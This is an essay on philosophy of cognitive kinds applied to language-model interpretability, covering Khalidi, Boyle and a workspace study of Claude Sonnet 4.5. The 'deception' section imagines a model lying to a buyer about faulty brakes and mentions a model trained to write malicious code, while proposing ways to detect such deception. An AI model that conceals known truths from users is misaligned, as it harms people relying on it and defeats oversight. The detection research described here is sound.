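Khalidi defines kinds by their place in networks of causes. In *Cognitive Kinds*, the first chapter of his book *Cognitive Ontology*, he applies that definition to the mind. He thinks a mental category is real if it helps scientists describe what causes what. He rejects some philosophers' view that nothing real can depend on minds, because minds are themselves part of the world. Money, for example, depends on how people treat it but still has effects.

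Khalidi locates cognitive causes using a distinction from the vision researcher David Marr. A computational explanation covers what task a system performs and why, an algorithmic one describes the steps and representations it uses, and an implementational one describes its physical parts. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A computational explanation describes what the monkeys see or hear, which call they give, and why those predators matter to them, but not how a monkey's brain gets from the sight of an eagle to the right call. Khalidi places cognition broadly at the computational level, so systems with very different internal workings could belong to one cognitive kind. This makes it easier to argue that cognitive kinds include neural networks.

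His other main claim is that a thinker's environment and history often help determine which cognitive kind a state or capacity belongs to, which makes it harder to extend these kinds to neural networks. On his view, episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, evolved to record exceptions to general knowledge. For example, I may know that the bakery opens at eight and also remember finding it shut last Tuesday. A state is a memory of my tenth birthday only if it carries a trace of that birthday. If an accident gave a stranger a brain exactly like mine, he would not have this memory, even if he seemed to recall the party vividly.

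A chatbot can quote what a user wrote ten minutes ago, and the quotation has the causal link to the event that episodic memory requires. But the whole conversation is still in the model's input, so the model is a little like someone rereading a letter. Whether the ability counts as episodic memory would also depend on what training selected it for. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, which in a story often requires keeping track of facts that hold only in that story. One could argue either way about whether this function is similar enough to that of episodic memory.

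In *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, Zina Ward argues that Khalidi confuses the signs of a state with what makes it that state. A rumbling stomach is a sign of hunger, but it isn't what hunger is. Similarly, episodic memories usually come from past events, but they don't have to, because false memories are episodic memories too. Khalidi answers that a false memory counts as episodic because the same capacity produced it. Ward replies that neuroscientists could also classify a pattern of brain activity by the region that produced it, so this sort of history would not distinguish cognitive kinds from neural ones.

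Their disagreement affects what interpretability can establish. Suppose an engineer made a copy of a trained model by typing in its exact weights. If Ward is right about a given category, the copy belongs to it whenever the original does. If Khalidi is right, the copy may not belong to it, and researchers could not find this out by reading the weights, because they would have to know how the model got them.

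Sullivan (2023), in *Who's In and Who's Out of the Cognitive Kinding Game?*, questions where Khalidi gets his norms for classifying cognition. Khalidi holds that cognitive scientists are better placed than neuroscientists to discover cognitive kinds because they look more widely for the causes of cognition. Sullivan agrees that his norms are good, but she argues that they determine how he describes cognitive science, when he was supposed to draw them from its practice. If the norms are really advice about how to classify cognition, neuroscientists could follow them too, and she asks whether neuroscientists can definitely be ruled out as discoverers of cognitive kinds.

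Her doubt seems fair, because practice is less orderly than the norms. Researchers group rats in mazes, birds returning to their nests and London taxi drivers under "spatial memory", and different laboratories use the same memory terms differently. Interpretability researchers, much like neuroscientists, start from parts. If Sullivan is right, they too could discover cognitive kinds, provided they looked beyond the weights to training and use.

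Weiskopf (2024), in *Computation as the Boundary of the Cognitive*, objects that defining cognition as computation in Marr's sense excludes mental representations from cognition. He points out that theories of concepts are mostly about representations and the processes that use them. The objection matters for neural networks because interpretability is largely the study of representations.

### Why functions do not match parts one to one

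Khalidi gives two reasons why cognitive functions don't each have their own part of the brain. If they did, researchers could look for a similar part in a network.

One is multiple realisation, where different systems carry out the same function with different structures. The eyes of insects and vertebrates differ greatly in structure, but both provide sight. Several parts of one system cooperating on a function is not an example, because a scientist could identify the function with the whole group. The clock and pizza procedures for modular addition are a small example of multiple realisation. Someone who searched a pizza network for the clock's multiplication step would not find it, though the network adds accurately.

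The other reason is reuse, where one structure serves several functions. Studies of patients with brain damage led scientists to associate the hippocampus with episodic memory and navigation. Brain imaging has since implicated it in perception, attention, working memory and language. Michael Anderson, whose theory of neural reuse Khalidi adopts, argues that reuse occurs at every scale. If he is right, dividing the hippocampus into smaller areas would not give each area a single function. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, single neurons take part in both sensing and movement, and chemical changes can make the same neuron contribute to opposite behaviours.

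Researchers apply the defender's strategy to neural networks when they use sparse autoencoders to split the activity of polysemantic neurons into directions, hoping that each direction has one function. This may work, but later layers could use a single direction in several ways, in which case features would not correspond one-to-one with functions.

So researchers can't tell whether a network has a capacity just from whether it contains a humanlike part. This doesn't make the search hopeless. Khalidi accepts that reuse alone doesn't stop neuroscientists from matching functions to the brain, if they include all the relevant connections and chemistry. He sees a more serious obstacle in the fact that two identical brains, or networks, could have different histories.

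### Whether "concept" is one kind

Some cognitive categories may not be kinds even in people. Psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge people draw on when they sort things and reason about them. Edouard Machery argues that the word covers several kinds. What someone knows about dogs may include a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), exemplars (memories of particular dogs), and a theory of what makes dogs the way they are. Machery holds that these have nothing in common beyond their general role in thought. If so, psychologists can't use findings about prototypes to draw conclusions about theories, and they would do better without the word "concept".

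Weiskopf replies in *The Theoretical Indispensability of Concepts* that a shared function can be enough for a kind, and that scientists discover such kinds by investigation. Creatures with concepts, unlike creatures without them, can think about things they are not perceiving and combine information from unrelated subjects.

Khalidi's position falls between the two. According to *Concepts*, a commentary on his book, he divides concepts into prototypes, theories, and processes that draw on perception, movement and emotion. The commentary adds that if external factors help to define a cognitive kind, there may be a new reason to accept several sorts of concept instead of abandoning the category of concepts.

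The question of whether a network has the concept of a dog is therefore too vague. A direction that is strongly active for labradors and weakly active for hairless breeds would resemble a prototype. To look for something like a theory, a researcher could describe to the network a dog that surgeons have altered to look like a sheep, and ask what the dog's puppies will look like. If removing the direction impaired the network's ability to recognize labradors but did not change its answer about the puppies, Machery's division would apply to the network as well. If one set of directions supported both abilities, "concept" might be a better category for networks than for people.

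### Boyle's question about capacities

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes a recurring argument in research on animals and AI. For example, a rat frees a trapped cagemate at some cost to itself, and an optimist concludes that the rat has empathy. A sceptic points to a difference from human empathy. The optimist replies that the sceptic's definition is too strict because it would exclude some human empathy. Both sides know the same facts, and it becomes unclear what would settle the matter.

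Boyle proposes that when we ask whether a system has a cognitive capacity, we should be asking whether its capacity belongs to the same natural kind as ours. She adopts Magnus's view that kinds are relative to a domain, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies the domain. She illustrates this with the bears of the ABC islands, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears. They can interbreed with polar bears, so a geneticist may count them as polar bears. But they are brown and have adapted to their environment as brown bears do, so an ecologist will not. The two scientists don't contradict each other, because they are using different kinds that grew out of the same attempt to understand large white bears in the Arctic.

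Her main AI example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played Move 37, which commentators agreed no human player would have made and which later proved crucial. Many people called the move creative. The philosopher Marta Halina supports this view by noting that AlphaGo builds a tree of possible moves and compares their expected value, much as people imagine different outcomes when they solve a problem. But AlphaGo can't apply what it has learned even to minor variants of Go, so a sceptic who thinks creativity must extend across subjects will deny that it is creative.

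Boyle would first ask what each side wants to explain. In the science of human cognition, AlphaGo's search almost certainly doesn't count as mental simulation, the ability to imagine outcomes, because people rely on the hippocampus for this and AlphaGo doesn't have one. But everyone already knew that, so anyone who asks whether AlphaGo simulates must have in mind a broader domain that includes other sorts of mind. In that domain the answer is open and depends on which predictions the shared category supports. If people and AlphaGo both chose better moves in unfamiliar positions when they had longer to explore, a category covering both would be useful. But anyone who inferred from human creativity that AlphaGo could devise a strategy for a differently shaped board would be wrong. There could be one kind that includes both players and a narrower one that includes only Lee Sedol, and people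 might reasonably use "creative" for either.

Some psychologists would rather ask which mechanisms a system has than which capacities. Boyle agrees that mechanisms are often essential evidence, but she gives three reasons why this won't end the disputes. First, researchers can't break empathy into its mechanisms without some view of what empathy is. Second, different domains may require different ways of breaking it down. Third, two mechanisms can be as hard to compare as two capacities. For example, AlphaGo's tree search and human imagination both compare possible outcomes but do so through different steps, so whether they count as the same mechanism depends on how much detail we include in the description.

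Boyle's account limits how freely people can choose a domain to get the answer they want. The category must include the familiar human cases and must predict better than its rivals, so a company that wants to advertise a product as creative cannot choose just any generous domain. Two careful researchers could still give the public opposite answers and both be right, if they chose different domains.

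### A feature labelled "deception"

A sparse autoencoder might have a feature that activates on passages about liars, forgers and double agents, which a researcher labels "deception". The feature may only detect the topic. If it belongs to the same kind as human deception, it should also play a part when the model itself deceives someone.

Boyle's approach suggests that it helps to specify the domain before testing whether deception extends to neural networks. Biologists say that certain female fireflies deceive males of other species by copying the flashes of those species' females, then eat the males. Deception in this sense doesn't require the firefly to have a plan. A court trying someone for fraud, however, considers whether the defendant knew the truth and meant to mislead. People who oversee AI systems usually need a category closer to the court's, because a system that tracks the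 truth and works to conceal it may find another way to do so if its first attempt fails.

A researcher could then compare cases in which the topic and the act come apart:

| Situation | An entry that detects the topic | An entry that takes part in deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a play about a liar | Active | Inactive |
| The prompt records that a car's brakes are faulty, and the model tells a buyer they are fine | Inactive | Active |
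| The prompt records that the brakes work, and the model says they are fine | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model has misread the record and says that faulty brakes are fine | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model writes lines for a lying salesman in a story, at the reader's request | Active | Inactive |

The cases about brakes are the most informative because the model gives the same answer in all of them, while the facts and the model's interpretation of them differ. They also show that a test for deception needs a test for something like belief. To tell a lie from a mistake, the researcher has to find where the model represents the brakes as faulty. If she changes that representation to one of working brakes, the deception entry should become inactive even though the answer stays the same.

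She should then suppress the entry in the case where the model lies. If the entry helps produce the lie, the model should now say that the brakes are faulty, and it should still be able to discuss brakes and summarise plays. A vague answer would be less convincing evidence, since damage to almost any part of a model can make its answers worse. Finally, an entry that she found with cars should also predict deception about something else, such as bugs in a program, because otherwise it may represent only dishonest salesmanship.

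### The global workspace claim

A larger claim of the same sort concerns conscious access, which makes information available for a person to report and reason with. According to global workspace theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work separately, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of them can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains something similar. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

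They looked for representations that the model is ready to put into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The researchers calculated how a small change in it affects the final layer at that token and later ones, then averaged over tokens and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

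Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output weights then convert the result into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over contexts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in any one context. This method, called the Jacobian lens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that consist of a few such directions.

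The researchers chose the J-space because the model could report its contents, then tested whether it had other properties of a workspace. They asked the model to work out $3^2-2$ silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. In another experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space left most basic abilities intact but impaired performance on tasks that required flexible reasoning.

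The researchers also report three structural signatures:

- The J-space has coherent contents mainly in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the model the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows the next word.
- Its capacity is limited. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in any layer and holds about 25 active concepts.
- Its directions interact with the weights before and after them more broadly than other directions do, as one would expect if many parts of the model write to it and read from it.

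The language experiment is strong evidence that these properties cluster. One swap changed three different answers without disturbing the model's fluent Spanish, and selecting directions for their effect on the model's output did not guarantee that result. The broad connections to later layers are weaker evidence, because the lens picks out directions that affect the output across many contexts, and many later components are likely to use such directions. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, as the researchers acknowledge.

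The lens also gives some evidence about deception. It showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code. But it also showed "fake" and "fraud" when a model read fabricated search results meant to deceive it. Such words may therefore mark the recognition of deceit, whoever is deceiving. To show that "trick" helps to produce malicious code, researchers would have to remove the model's representation of it and check whether the code became harmless.

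### What the brain's workspace has and the J-space may lack

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but also describe important differences from the brain.

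The main one is ignition, in which brain activity rises suddenly and sustains itself when a person becomes aware of a stimulus. A slightly weaker stimulus produces a small response that soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache thought the first draft of the Anthropic paper showed nothing like this. Anthropic's researchers then found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the J-space settled abruptly on one interpretation in later layers. Dehaene and Naccache consider this progress but not yet a full demonstration.

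The J-space also differs from human working memory in capacity. Most estimates for humans are three or four items, well below the J-space's 25 concepts, though many of those concepts overlap and a later analysis found about six coherent ideas at a time. When the model had to maintain a concept while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately. The brain also sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, and the theory predicts special neurons with long connections. A transformer has no such loops while processing a single token, and the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Dehaene and Naccache consider details such as dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but they still urge caution about comparisons with human minds, partly because the model has no body or lasting episodic memory.

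Whether these differences exclude the J-space from the kind depends on what the kind is for. A neurologist checking whether an unresponsive patient is aware of anything may depend on signs of ignition, and findings about the J-space would be of little help. Someone who studies how any system makes one result available for many tasks could group the J-space with its counterpart in the brain, because in both, changing a shared item alters reports and reasoning while routine processing continues. The present evidence supports this broad kind much better than the neurologist's narrow one.

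Khalidi's claims about level and history count against even the broad kind. A workspace is an arrangement for sharing representations, so it belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. If cognitive kinds exist only at the computational level, a workspace isn't a cognitive kind in people either, which seems to strengthen Weiskopf's objection. History may also separate people from transformers. According to the theory, conscious access evolved to connect processors that had worked in isolation, while a transformer begins training with no such division. A defender could reply that both histories favoured the same arrangement because it is useful to store a result once and read it many times. The J-space would then be a case of convergent evolution, like the octopus's eye.

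### Old categories or new ones

The best reason to extend a category from minds to networks is that doing so yields predictions. If the J-space is a workspace, there is reason to expect ignition, or sudden activation, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest how to test for it. Researchers could show a model that accepts images the same picture at different levels of contrast. If the comparison with the brain holds, the response of early layers should grow gradually with contrast, while the J-space should switch on abruptly at some point. Near that point, repeated runs should divide into clear detections and clear misses. Two concepts that compete for the workspace should also interfere with each other.

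Categories borrowed from psychology can also mislead. A person who attends to one conversation at a party misses most of a nearby one. We can't infer from the name "attention head" that a transformer has a similar limit, because each layer has many heads and each head can draw on every earlier position at once. By contrast, researchers invented the category "induction head" for networks, and no theory of human attention would lead anyone to look for the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on.

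The J-space may need a category of its own for similar reasons. It has separate contents at every token, and later tokens can draw on information from earlier ones. If that arrangement matters more than the resemblance to a brain, a model should be able to hold two concepts at different tokens with little interference. The J-space might also be organised by the model's vocabulary. A model would then reason more easily with ideas named by a single token than with equally familiar ideas that need several. If the lens alone imposes this organisation, the number of tokens should make no difference.

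Researchers who test these predictions may revise the category as well as their view of the network. Boyle describes this possibility for insight, the sudden solution of a problem after a period of being stuck. If psychologists found no special mechanism behind insight, they could say that it doesn't exist, divide it into several kinds of problem-solving, or decide that it is really the feeling that accompanies a solution. Researchers would have the same choices if the J-space failed the test for ignition but still passed the swap tests. They could deny that the model has a workspace, divide workspaces into those with ignition and those without, or conclude that ignition is only how brains happen to implement a workspace.
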